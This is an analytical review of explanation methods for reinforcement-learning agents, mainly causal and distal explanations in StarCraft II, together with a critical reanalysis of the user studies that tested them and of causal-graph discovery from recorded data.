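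Readers are likely to notice the difference between enabling an outcome and merely coming before it. Frosch, Cowley and Johnson-Laird, in *Causes, enablers, and the law*, distinguish enablers from causes by what is possible with and without each event. In one of their stories, Mary throws a lighted cigarette into a bush. Just as it is going out, Laura throws petrol on it, and the fire burns down a neighbour's house. The petrol is sufficient for the fire once the cigarette is there, but without the cigarette there is no fire whether or not Laura throws the petrol. Mary's action is therefore the enabler and Laura's the cause. In general, an enabler is necessary for the outcome, while a cause is sufficient once the enabler is present and nothing else interferes.

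Frosch and colleagues gave six such stories to students in three experiments, with 34, 20 and 32 participants. The students rated how far each person had caused the outcome rather than enabled it. They distinguished reliably between the two roles in all three experiments, and they assigned enablers less responsibility, shorter prison sentences and lower damages. In the third experiment each story mentioned only one of the two people, so the students could not rely on the order of the two actions. The stories all involved wrongdoing, and the participants were students, but the result suggests that ordinary readers attach a definite meaning to "enable", so a program that uses the word to mean "usually comes before" will mislead them.

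In StarCraft II, an order to train a marine produces nothing if the agent has no barracks. Once the agent has built barracks, the same order produces a marine. Under the definition, the first barracks are therefore the enabler and the order is the cause. Madumal and colleagues use this case when they introduce distal actions.

A habit can produce the same record without any enabling. Suppose the agent has barracks, its army is far below the cap, and it usually trains a unit after building a depot. The depot isn't needed for that unit, because there was already room for it. The following table compares the two cases with invented numbers:

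| | First barracks, then a marine | Unneeded depot, then a marine |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent trains a marine next | 90 times in 100 | 90 times in 100 |
| How often it could have trained one without the building | 0 times in 100 | 100 times in 100 |
| Predicted distal action | train a marine | train a marine |
| Result of the filter | accepted | accepted |
| Whether the building enabled the marine | yes | no |

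The network learns only from the top row because its target is the action the agent took. The filter doesn't help, because training is on the depot's causal chain in every state. The program would use the same sentence in both cases. Even barracks enable training only some of the time. In the viewer's original question, the agent already had two barracks, so it could have trained units without a third.

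More data of the same kind would not remove the problem. An agent that has learned to play well rarely tries to train marines without barracks, so the data contains few of the failures that would show barracks are required. Even if the agent made such attempts early in its own learning, the network would still classify them as training marines, because it predicts which action the agent chose, not whether the action worked.

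A proper test would change the present action and observe whether the later one is still possible. Where the game allows a program to return to a saved state, the procedure is simple:

1. From the state in question, let the agent take its action, A, and then try the proposed distal action, B.
2. Return to the same state, replace A with a different action, and try B at the same moment.
3. Conclude that A enabled B if B works in the first run and fails in the second. If the game involves chance, repeat both runs many times and compare how often B works.

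Doing nothing is the natural replacement for A, but some games don't offer it, and a replacement that also makes B possible would hide the effect of A. A backup can hide it too. If the agent has just ordered two barracks and either would be enough, it can still train units when one is removed. Halpern and Pearl's treatment of the two arsonists suggests holding the second barracks as not built while testing the first. The result applies only to a particular time, since an agent that skips the barracks now can build them and train units later.

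Attacks need a different measure, because an agent can attack with either 10 units or 19. A program could run the attack from both positions and compare how many enemy units and buildings each attack destroys. If the larger army destroys many more, the explanation could accurately state that the agent trains units to make its attack more effective, and the viewer would have a number to check.

The explanation program is separate from the agent, so it can run such tests in the simulator where the agent trained, even if the agent is model-free and never plans with the simulator. Madumal and colleagues could object that a model-free agent has no model with which to run the tests. This objection has more force for a robot or another system outside a simulator, where nobody can return to an earlier state. For such a system, a program could consult a list of each action's preconditions, written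 by a person or recovered from recorded data.

Replaying a saved state can show that barracks make marines possible in the game, but not that the agent built the barracks to get marines. To check that, researchers could train a second agent in a version of the game without marines. If it still built barracks, the marines would be a poor explanation of the choice. Training a second agent takes much more computation than replaying a saved state, and it shows what training rewards rather than what one network computes.

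### Explaining an action by the rewards it leads to

An explanation can also describe the future without naming any later action. Many agents estimate their expected total discounted reward as a single number. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining an Agent’s Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* that this number doesn't show which rewards the agent expects or when. After discounting, a small reward now and a larger one later can have the same value. In StarCraft II, the first might come from an immediate attack and the second from a larger attack after training more units.

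Towers (2025) proves in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* that the estimated value of an action can be split into an expected reward for each future step. The method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, changes the agent's network so that it outputs the next N expected rewards. Towers retrained existing agents with this change on Atari video games and plotted the next 40 rewards they expected. The plots can also show how the expected rewards of two actions differ at each step, such as firing and doing nothing in the submarine game Seaquest.

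A separate survey tested whether such explanations help people work out an agent's goal. The 100 participants saw explanations of decisions in Ms Pacman and had to identify which of four goals the agent was pursuing. One explanation used a language model to turn the expected rewards into sentences for readers without technical knowledge, and another showed videos of similar past decisions. Towers reports that participants preferred these forward-looking explanations to two baseline methods and identified the goals significantly more accurately with them. Identifying a goal is a useful test because an agent's next move can be easy to predict even when its goal is unclear, as with the CoinRun agent that ran right and ignored the coin. The survey did not include distal explanations, so its results don't show which approach works better.

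The two approaches give a viewer different information. The rewards could show that the benefit of a depot comes much later than that of an attack, but not that the agent must train units in between. A distal explanation identifies the training but not when the benefit will arrive. Madumal and colleagues' recurrent network outputs an expected total reward along with the distal action, but their definition of an explanation does not include it. The rewards come from the agent's own estimates and require no causal graph, but someone has to modify and retrain the agent's network.

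Expected rewards can also be used to contrast two actions. If a network estimates the sequence of rewards that would follow from building a depot and from building barracks, the differences between the two sequences show when one choice begins to look better to the agent. The agent's expectations may be wrong about the game, and a difference in rewards doesn't reveal which later action produced it. The method is also harder to apply to the StarCraft II agent, because algorithms of the type that trained it estimate the value of states and not of individual actions. Towers also adapts the method to such estimates, but comparing a depot with barracks would then require knowing the state that each choice leads to.

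## What people learned from the explanations

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on people twice. In 2019 they compared action influence models with relevant-variable explanations and with no explanation, and in 2020 they compared distal explanations with the older causal ones. The main measure in both studies was task prediction, in which a person reads explanations of an agent's past actions, watches a new clip and predicts what comes next.

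### Predictions by 120 people

In the first study, Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and split them into four groups of 30. Participants learned to recognise the StarCraft II agent's actions, then watched five 15-second clips and asked as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. The first group received causal explanations, each with a text and the relevant part of the action influence graph. The second received a more detailed version whose graph also showed the smaller actions that make up each of the agent's four actions. The third received relevant-variable explanations built from a template by Khan and colleagues, and the fourth saw only the clips.

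Participants then watched eight new 10-second clips and chose what they thought the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16. In four of the clips, a causal chain from the training clips was enough to explain the behaviour. Participants did slightly worse on the other four, which showed new behaviour that they could work out only by combining chains.

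| Condition | Mean score out of 16 | Mean if "I don't know" earns 0 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 10.10 | 63% |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 8.93 | 56% |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 8.47 | 53% |

The percentages are calculated from the second column of scores. Giving half marks for "I don't know" hardly changed the scores, so participants must have chosen it only about six times in 960 predictions.

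The causal group scored 2.40 points more than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and 1.97 more than the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). These p-values come from the paper's table. The paper's text swaps them, but the table is probably right, because the rescored test gives 0.005 and 0.035 for the same comparisons. The detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than either baseline (p = 0.097 and 0.316), although they came from the same method. They also did not do significantly worse than the simpler causal explanations, so the study leaves open whether the extra detail did any harm.

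A gain of 2.40 points is about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. The confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 4.27 points, so the true benefit could be between about a quarter of a prediction and two.

How good 53% is depends on how many actions participants could choose from. The paper describes three options, including "I don't know". If that leaves two actions, guessing between them would be right half the time, and people who had only watched the game did hardly better than that.

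Within the causal group, people who asked more questions did not score significantly higher (p = 0.33). This is weak evidence against the explanations, since the most confused participants may have asked the most questions.

### Satisfaction and trust

After each of the five training clips, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table shows how much higher the causal group's ratings were.

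| Quality | Compared with relevant variables | p | Compared with no explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +0.87 | 0.012 | +0.71 | 0.061 |
| Sufficient detail | +1.01 | 0.002 | +0.75 | 0.039 |
| Satisfying | +0.74 | 0.029 | +0.63 | 0.082 |
| Helped understanding | +0.40 | 0.316 | +0.33 | 0.497 |

People rated the causal explanations above the relevant-variable ones on three qualities, but above no explanation only on sufficient detail. The gaps are larger in the first comparison than in the second, so people rated the relevant-variable explanations slightly below no explanation. The differences were smallest for understanding, which the prediction test was supposed to measure.

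Trust did not improve significantly on any of its four ratings, which covered confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Madumal and colleagues state this in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they list understanding, satisfaction and trust and then write that causal explanations "perform better on these measures". The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the mistake by listing trust among the improvements, while an earlier survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports the result correctly.

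Madumal and colleagues suggest that the null result on trust may have arisen because people need more time with the agent, or because the agent "is simply not a trustworthy" player. If the agent is untrustworthy, the null result may not be a failure, because a good explanation should not raise trust in it. The researchers hypothesized that better understanding promotes trust, but their analysis compares trust across types of explanation. A more direct test would check whether the people who predicted best also trusted the agent most, and whether that trust was deserved.

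### Three scenarios and 90 people

The second study, in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, used three scenarios built with StarCraft II:

- In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and attacks the enemy, as in the earlier study.
- In the rescue scenario, the agent uses an aircraft to bring a missing unit back to base, with an armed unit to help against enemies.
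- In the collaborative scenario, the agent controls one part of the map and the participant the other. Together they put up a series of structures that lead to an "elite" unit, which the participant then takes to a base.

Each of the 90 participants saw all three scenarios, one without explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. Thirty people saw each pairing of scenario and explanation, and each answered four questions about it. The options were three actions and "I don't know", so someone guessing among the actions would be right a third of the time. The next table gives the proportion of correct answers, with p-values from the main test.

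| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal | p, distal against causal | p, distal against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.297 | < 0.001 |
| Rescue | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| Collaborative | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

Distal explanations did better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario. They also led causal explanations by 7 points in the adversarial scenario and 9 in the rescue scenario, but groups of 30 are too small to show whether gaps of that size are real.

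The results in the adversarial row also partially replicate the same team's 2019 result. In both studies, causal explanations raised correct predictions by 15 percentage points over no explanation, from 53% to 68% in 2019 and from 38% to 53% in 2020. The lower accuracy in 2020 would make sense if participants chose among three actions instead of two.

### Four answers from one person

The published tests treat each answer as if it came from a different person. The chi-squared value for causal explanations against none in the adversarial scenario is 5.437, and the formula for comparing two proportions returns that value with 120 answers per condition:

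0.15² / (0.458 × 0.542 × 2/120) = 5.44

Here 0.15 is the difference between the two proportions, and 0.458 is the proportion of correct answers across both conditions. The published results give the causal score in the adversarial scenario as 0.53 in one row and 0.50 in another. The same calculation shows that 0.53 is correct, because using 0.53 gives both published values for that scenario, 5.437 and 1.085, whereas using 0.50 would make the second value 2.42.

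But the 120 answers came from 30 people, and a person who understands the agent tends to get several of their four answers right. If two answers from one person have a correlation of ρ, the chi-squared value should be divided by 1 + 3ρ. It must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. The benefit of causal explanations in the adversarial scenario would lose significance at a correlation of only 0.14.

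The main result is much less sensitive to correlation between each person's answers. The comparison of distal and causal explanations in the collaborative scenario has a chi-squared value of 25.5, which would fall only to 6.4 even if each person's four answers were always all right or all wrong. In the other two scenarios, the advantages of distal explanations over no explanations would remain statistically significant with correlations of up to about 0.5.

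Madumal and colleagues also report t-tests, with p-values consistent with paired tests on 30 pairs of people. Each person saw only one type of explanation within a scenario, so the pairs are arbitrary. Arbitrary pairing wastes some information but does not create false differences, and these tests treat each person, rather than each answer, as one observation. They lead to the same conclusions about distal explanations. For causal explanations compared with no explanation, the p-values in the three scenarios are 0.056, 0.169 and 0.537, none of which is significant. The evidence that causal chains help people predict therefore comes mostly from the 2019 study, though the 2020 adversarial result is in the same direction.

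The satisfaction ratings roughly follow the predictions. Madumal and colleagues compared the share of ratings that were 5 out of 5. In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations received that rating 40 to 42% of the time on each of the four qualities, and causal explanations 18 to 23%. In the rescue scenario the two were nearly equal, with causal explanations slightly ahead on three qualities. In the adversarial scenario, distal explanations were ahead on all four, but the difference was significant only for sufficient detail (56% against 40%).

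These tests again treat 120 ratings as independent, which is a stronger assumption for ratings than for predictions because some people give fives to almost everything. Counting only fives also ignores changes lower on the scale, such as a rise from 2 to 4.

### Why the collaborative scenario may be special

In the collaborative scenario, participants answered "What would you do next?" instead of predicting what the agent would do. Madumal and colleagues do not establish why distal explanations helped so much more here, but the structure of the task suggests a reason.

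Suppose, with invented names, that the players need a workshop, then a tower, then the elite unit. A causal explanation for building the workshop includes only the immediate result, a workshop, and the final goal, the elite unit. A distal explanation adds that the workshop enables the tower. A participant who later sees a finished workshop and is asked for the next step can answer "build the tower" after reading the distal explanation but not the causal one. In the adversarial scenario, the agent instead repeats the same few actions, and the difficulty is predicting when it will switch from training to attacking. Knowing that training comes before attacking does little to help with that.

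Prior knowledge probably contributes too. Madumal and colleagues note that participants may have used common sense, especially in the rescue and adversarial scenarios. In the rescue scenario, participants were right 62% of the time without any explanation, which left less room to improve. By contrast, they could not have already known the order of construction on a custom map.

If this account is right, the study shows that people learn the order of steps from distal explanations. It is less clear whether they learn anything about the agent, because the participant's best action depends mainly on what the structures require. A control text could test this by listing the construction steps in order without explaining the agent's choices. If its readers also scored about 0.81, the benefit would come from the instructions rather than the explanation of the agent.

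Participants watched a video and then answered these questions by choosing from a list. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggest judging explanations for teamwork by the team's score, although they warn that a team can also score well without any explanation. Here, that would mean counting the elite units that people and the agent deliver together. Testing people again later would also help, because in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), people who had seen an explanation of a robot's strategy tended to do better in their first collaboration with it, but the explanations did not prepare them for later collaborations.

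### Eight experienced players

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL, which learns a causal graph from recorded games, on eight people who had played real-time strategy games for more than seven years. The players saw a position in MicroRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game used for research, and answered a multiple-choice question about what would happen next. With the causal graph for the position, they answered all eight questions correctly. In the control condition, they had no graph but could look back at earlier positions and inspect SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and they answered four out of eight correctly.

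Every player worked under both conditions and answered different questions in each. If each answered one question per condition, as the totals suggest, four players did better with the graph and none did worse. Four differences would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight (p = 0.125). Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they did not design it for quantitative comparisons.

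The questions also favoured the graph. In one published example, players had to say which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Anyone whose graph linked the enemy's heavy units to the agent's units could look for the answer along an arrow, while people without a graph had to work it out from the game. Such a question tests whether players can read a causal graph and whether the graph is right. Both matter, but they cover less than understanding an agent's strategy does. The graph was also sometimes hard to read. One player saw two unit types that each reduced the other and needed the experimenter's help to recognise a trade-off in production.

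The players rated the graphs for single positions highly, with an average of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent. On the trust questions, they averaged 4.38 for confidence that the agent would act as explained, 4.00 for being able to anticipate its moves and 4.75 for the explanations being consistent with its strategy. There was no comparison group, and the players gave their feedback in video calls with the experimenter, which may have made them more generous. These ratings don't contradict the null result of 2019, which came from comparing groups.

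### What a correct prediction shows

Predictions are better evidence than ratings because they are right or wrong whatever the participant thinks of the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend prediction tests because they are easy to check and usable in any environment, but they also point out that an agent's next action may be easy to guess and reveals little about its behaviour over hundreds of steps. These tests have another drawback for distal explanations in particular, because an explanation can't name the agent's next action without giving away the answer, even though that action may be what a user most needs to know. The 2020 study avoided giving away answers directly by testing people on new clips, but a distal explanation still teaches people which action tends to follow which.

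Participants could also score well by learning the game. In the two studies, they rated their own StarCraft II experience at an average of 2.02 and 1.47 out of 5, so most were close to beginners. An explanation that links depots to army size and army size to destroyed buildings teaches some of the rules. Since the agent plays sensibly, anyone who knows the rules can predict some of its moves. Neither study had a group that received the same facts about the game without any reference to the agent, such as the whole action influence graph with a short description. Comparing results with such a group would show how much of the 15-point gain depends on explaining the agent's decisions.

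Madumal and colleagues tested people's predictions in new situations, but the agent's goal matched the goal in the explanations. Testing people on a flawed agent, such as the CoinRun agent that ignores coins, would further separate the two kinds of knowledge.

Predicting an agent's next move is also different from knowing its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to pursue four goals in Ms Pacman: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to identify each agent's goal, which they would get right 25% of the time by guessing.

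| Explanation | Correct goals | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People who read sentences describing the agent's next action scored close to chance here, though the same sentences would let them score 100% on a next-action test. The expected-reward texts also did poorly for most goals. The main exception was losing a life (50.5%), which people could recognise because it was the only goal with negative rewards. Only the videos were clearly better than guessing across all goals, so these results are less favourable to forward-looking explanations than Towers's account of a Ms Pacman survey with the same number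 of people and goals.

People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurately they answered. They rated the sentences almost as highly as the videos, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Those who were "very confident" about an answer based on a sentence were right 20.8% of the time. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how easy or understandable people said an explanation was. This weakens the case for relying on satisfaction scores in any of the studies above. Some participants said they found the survey or the explanations confusing, so clearer instructions might have raised the scores.

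### Comparisons by other researchers

No independent team appears to have repeated either StarCraft II study. User studies are uncommon in this field. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues that found them in only 16 of 74 papers. Towers and colleagues did not include a causal method in their own comparison, and Nashed and colleagues left action influence models out of their user studies.

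The closest independent evidence comes from a different method tested in a similar way. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) train extra models alongside an agent to learn how strongly each source of reward influences the agent in each state. A typical explanation is that going up feels safer because the path down passes near dangerous blue obstacles. They tested these explanations by asking 81 people to predict whether an agent in a small grid would go up or down.

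Every participant's first prediction was wrong by design, because the program set which objects were dangerous only after the participant had answered. Participants then saw the correct answer, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and made two more predictions. Both were right for 86% of participants who saw the new explanations, 67% of those who saw average expected rewards, 63% of those who saw a heat map of expected rewards and 55% of those who saw no explanation.

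As in the 2019 study, an explanation that linked actions to named things in the environment helped people predict the agent's behavior. But with about 20 people in each group, only the difference from no explanation was significant. The abstract again claims more than the statistics support, presenting the new explanations as better than the other standard types. The new explanations received the highest average rating on every quality except trust. The study did not include an action influence model, so it doesn't show whether a causal graph would have done better than a sentence about what the agent avoids.

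## Causal graphs written by hand and graphs learned from data

Participants in both StarCraft II studies read explanations based on graphs that the researchers had drawn. The researchers chose the variables, the arrows between them and the action on each arrow. The program learns only the equations, although Madumal and colleagues write that their approach "learns a structural causal model during reinforcement learning".

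*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* states that the causal graphs were drawn by hand for the StarCraft II scenarios and the five other benchmarks. The published accuracy figures for all six domains therefore depend on those hand-drawn graphs and don't measure how well a program could find the causal structure itself.

### The case for drawing the graph

Madumal and colleagues argue that the arrows of a causal graph are much easier to write down than the equations. Learning a full model of an environment is difficult, but anyone who has played StarCraft II knows that barracks affect the size of the army. Once a person has specified the direction of an effect, a regression can estimate its size closely enough for an explanation. They add that the data can be used to test the assumed directions.

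The StarCraft II graph partly supports this argument. Nine variables and four actions allow 9 × 8 × 4 = 288 labelled arrows between different variables, and the graph has only 12. A person can dismiss most of the rest at once, because each action directly changes only one or two variables. But mistakes are still easy to make. For example, the graph has no arrow from depots to barracks, although a player can't build barracks without a depot, and the missing arrow makes the program discard a correct distal action.

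Data could expose some of these mistakes. To check the arrow from barracks to army size, a researcher could compare training steps that started with the same number of depots but different numbers of barracks. If the resulting armies did not differ, the arrow would be doubtful. Timing helps establish the arrow's direction, since an army counted after a step can't have caused the number of barracks before it. Finding a missing arrow takes more work, because the researcher has to test pairs of variables that nobody thought were connected. Both papers report how accurately the models predicted the agent's next action, even though a model with a wrong arrow can still predict accurately, and neither reports tests of individual arrows.

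*Distal Explanations* concedes that drawing graphs by hand may become infeasible in larger domains. It treats producing a graph as a separate problem from using one to explain, and leaves the first problem to future work. This division is reasonable, but it limits who can use the method. Someone must understand each new environment well enough to draw its graph, and the people who most need explanations often lack that understanding.

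### Testing whether an arrow belongs

Yu and colleagues use causal discovery to infer the arrows from recorded data instead of drawing them by hand. A person still has to supply the variables. Arrows can run only from inputs (the variables of the current state and the action) to outputs (the variables of the next state and any outcomes of the step, such as a crash).

One of their tasks is Build-Marine, a small StarCraft II game in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as it can. The six state variables are the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money, and the game time. The single action variable records what the agent builds, if anything. With seven inputs and six outputs, there are 42 possible arrows to test.

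The program draws an arrow from an input to an output if the two are statistically dependent when all the other inputs are held fixed:

uᵢ is a direct cause of vⱼ ⇔ uᵢ and vⱼ are dependent given every input except uᵢ

A graph learned from correlation alone would have too many arrows. The next table shows why, using invented records of an agent that builds more depots as the game goes on.

| Game time | Depots before | Action | Depots after |
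|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 3 | 2 | build a depot | 3 |
| Minute 5 | 2 | build a depot | 3 |
| Minute 9 | 6 | build a depot | 7 |
| Minute 11 | 6 | build a depot | 7 |

Time and the number of depots are positively correlated. But among records with the same number of depots before the action, time makes no difference to the number afterward, so the test rejects the arrow from time to depots.

Yu and colleagues describe two ways false arrows can arise. A policy may use one variable to choose an action that changes another, which makes the two correlated even if neither affects the other. Two variables may also be correlated because they share a history, even when the agent acts at random. Holding all the other inputs fixed removes both kinds of correlation.

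They prove that the rule finds exactly the right arrows, whatever policy collected the data, under two assumptions. One is that the outputs are independent of each other once all the inputs are known. A game can violate this assumption if an order to build sometimes fails by chance. Either the money falls and the number of buildings rises, or neither changes, so the two outputs remain linked even when every input is known.

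The other assumption, called causal faithfulness, is that variables are independent only where the graph lacks a connection, and never by coincidence. (It is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation.) Yu and colleagues cite a result that such coincidences are extremely rare. That result covers effects that happen to cancel out, but a policy can also hide an effect systematically. If an agent always takes the same action in the same state, the action never varies once the state is fixed, so no test can detect what the action does. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their LunarLander experiments by adding noise to the agent's policy while recording data.

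With limited data, the program also needs a threshold, η, for deciding when a dependence is strong enough to count. The paper is inconsistent about whether a smaller η gives a sparser or a denser graph. The proof in its appendix supports the sparser graph, which also fits the usual meaning of a significance level. If so, with η = 0.4 the program would keep about 40% of the arrows that should not exist.

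The choice of threshold η matters because sparse graphs are easier to read but predict less accurately. For the version of LunarLander with continuous engine throttles, Yu and colleagues used η = 0.05 for the graph they display and η = 0.4 to train an agent on the model. They say their approach can train an agent and explain it "through exactly the same model". They did this in Build-Marine, where η was 0.15 for both purposes, but not in the LunarLander example.

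### From one graph to a graph for each action

The tests produce a single graph that applies to all actions, but an action influence model must specify which arrows matter under each action. Yu and colleagues identify these arrows with attention, a technique in which a neural network learns how much weight to give each of its inputs.

Each output has its own network, which predicts the output's value from its direct causes. Every state variable i has a learned list of numbers, its key kᵢ. The network converts the action into another list, the query q. The weight of variable i is

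αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ · q))

where the sum covers all the state variables with an arrow to this output. The action receives the remaining weight, 1 / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ · q)). The network multiplies each input's contribution by its weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a prediction. Since the query depends only on the action, the weights change when the action changes but not when the state does.

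An arrow belongs to an action if its weight under that action exceeds a second threshold, τ. For example, suppose the output is the number of barracks after a step, and the tests found three causes for it: the current number of barracks, the number of depots and the amount of money. The scores kᵢ · q in the next table are invented, and the weights are calculated from them with the formula.

| Input | Score when building barracks | Weight | Score when training a marine | Weight |
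|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Depots | 2 | 0.53 | −2 | 0.02 |
| Money | 1 | 0.20 | −2 | 0.02 |
| The action itself | | 0.07 | | 0.12 |

When the agent builds barracks, the denominator is 1 + 2.72 + 7.39 + 2.72 = 13.83, so the weight of depots is 7.39 / 13.83 = 0.53. With τ = 0.1, all three arrows hold for building barracks, but only the arrow from the current number of barracks holds for training a marine. This is correct, because training a marine does not change the number of barracks.

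The result depends on τ, and Yu and colleagues do not give the value they used. If τ were 0.25, the arrow from money would disappear, even though building barracks requires money. The weights also have to add up to 1, so the more causes an output has, the less weight each one gets. If ten state variables mattered equally, each would have a weight below 0.1, and the program would drop them all at τ = 0.1. The network also multiplies each weight by a contribution that may be large or small, so a variable with a weight of 0.05 can change the prediction more than one with a weight of 0.5.

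### How many known arrows the method recovers

To measure accuracy, Yu and colleagues built an environment whose true causal graph they knew. It has five state variables and four actions. At every step, x₁ rises by about 1 and τ (not the attention threshold, which has the same symbol) rises by 5, 10 or 20, depending on the action. These two variables are strongly correlated, but neither causes the other. The variable x₃ depends on x₁ under one action, on x₂ under another and on neither under the remaining two.

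| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tests on all the data, then attention | 99.3% |
| Separate tests for each action | 97.0% |
| Attention alone, with every arrow allowed | 90.0% |

These figures look less impressive if the accuracy counts every possible arrow, because a program that drew no arrows would then score 74%. Five inputs, five outputs and four actions allow 100 possible arrows, and the environment's equations contain 26 of them. The combined method still made the fewest errors, averaging less than one wrong arrow in 100, compared with three for separate tests and ten for attention alone. But the comparison comes from one small artificial environment in which the right variables were known, so it doesn't show how accurate the method would be in StarCraft II.

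Build-Marine shows the kind of error that attention alone can make. Without the tests, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 when predicting the number of depots after the agent built some. The explanation would then be that the number of depots becomes 4 because the game time is 140. But game time was only correlated with the number of depots, because the agent always built more of them as time went on.

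The hand-drawn StarCraft II graph may have a similar weakness. It computes the number of depots from the number of workers. This arrow is true of the game, since workers build depots. But once the previous number of depots and the action are known, having 14 workers instead of 12 should make almost no difference to the new number of depots, so a conditional independence test would probably delete the arrow.

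Yu and colleagues also ran causal discovery on CartPole and LunarLander, two of the six domains for which Madumal and colleagues drew graphs, but did not compare the learned graphs with the hand-drawn ones. In CartPole, a researcher could check both graphs against the simulator's equations. A push changes the velocities of the cart and pole immediately, but their positions only at the next step. Counting every dependence in the equations, 11 of the 20 possible arrows are true.

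One of these arrows would be hard to find in a skilled agent's data. The pole's speed of rotation affects the cart's velocity, but the effect is proportional to the sine of the pole's angle, which is close to zero when the pole is nearly upright. A skilled agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so its data show very little of the effect. Data from a less skilled agent that often lets the pole tip would show it more clearly.

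### The chains in Build-Marine and LunarLander

The program builds its step-by-step chains by simulating the future with the learned model and letting the agent's policy choose the later actions. In the first step, it draws no arrows into variables that the action can't affect. For example, game time advances whatever the agent builds, so it can't be part of the reason for building a depot. Users can choose which rewards the chain should lead to.

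This improves on the original search, which ignores the labels on the arrows. In a simulated chain, a new depot leads to marines only if the agent's policy then trains them. The chain therefore depends partly on the agent, but it still doesn't show why the policy chose the first action.

The simulation also gives a better answer to "why not" questions. Yu and colleagues simulate the rejected action and keep the variables that appear in only one of the two chains or differ in value between them. This repairs the faulty selection rule in the original definition. For the action the agent took, they allow recorded data instead of a simulation, which brings back the risk of mistaking a model error for a difference between the actions.

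In the earlier Build-Marine example, the agent goes from 7 to 11 depots and ends with 6 marines. Yu and colleagues read the chain as showing that the agent builds depots so that it is allowed to build barracks and has enough supplies for marines. The learned graph correctly includes both rules, while the hand-drawn graph lacks the arrow from depots to barracks.

But neither rule seems to explain this particular decision. One depot is enough to permit barracks, and the agent already had seven. It had no marines, so those seven depots probably already left room for six. Although the arrows are true of the game in general, the four new depots may have contributed nothing to the six marines. Simulating the same steps without the new depots would show whether they did, but drawing the chain for the chosen action doesn't require this comparison.

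The LunarLander example has seven state variables, such as position, velocity and angle, and its three outcomes are fuel cost, crashing and coming to rest. The program learned the graph from 150,000 steps recorded with a trained agent. The causal chain includes only the rewards for getting closer to the landing site and for reducing the tilt. The engines first change the horizontal, vertical and angular velocities, which then change the distance and the angle. This order matches the physics, and the program learned it without anyone drawing the graph's arrows by hand.

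### When the agent has explored too little

The learned graphs also lack arrows that should be there. In LunarLander, no variable has an arrow to "at rest", although a lander comes to rest because of its speed and its contact with the ground. In Build-Marine, there is no arrow from workers to money, although workers gather the minerals that pay for everything else. In the example above, the agent's money rises from 330 to 465 on the same step that it adds two barracks, and a viewer could not tell from the graph where the money came from.

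Yu and colleagues attribute both gaps to a lack of suitable data. To detect the effect of workers, the test needs steps that differ in the number of workers but are similar in action, money, time and all other variables. An agent that rarely builds workers produces few such steps. In LunarLander, the lander comes to rest at most once per episode, at the end. If episodes lasted 300 steps, 150,000 steps would include at most 500 examples, which a test could easily overlook.

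A missing arrow of this kind is an error if the graph is meant to explain StarCraft II, since workers raise income whether or not the agent ever found out. It can also be correct information about the agent, which could not have learned this from its own experience. That might make it the most useful part of the graph for someone who wants to know why the agent builds so few workers.

The second reading is plausible in Build-Marine because of how the agent learned. The program used real steps from the game to update the model, then trained the policy on steps simulated by the model. If the model has no arrow from workers to money, extra workers never bring in extra money in the simulated games, so building them doesn't increase the policy's reward. The agent then builds few workers in the real game, and the arrow can stay missing because the next round of data again lacks the evidence for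 it.

The second reading is much weaker in LunarLander, because the agent had finished learning before the program recorded the 150,000 steps, and its earlier experience may have included evidence that the recording lacks. Yu and colleagues conclude from the missing arrows that coming to rest "is not an important consideration in the agent's policy". This doesn't follow, because the environment rewards the agent for coming to rest, and an agent that aims to do so in every episode would still produce only one example per episode.

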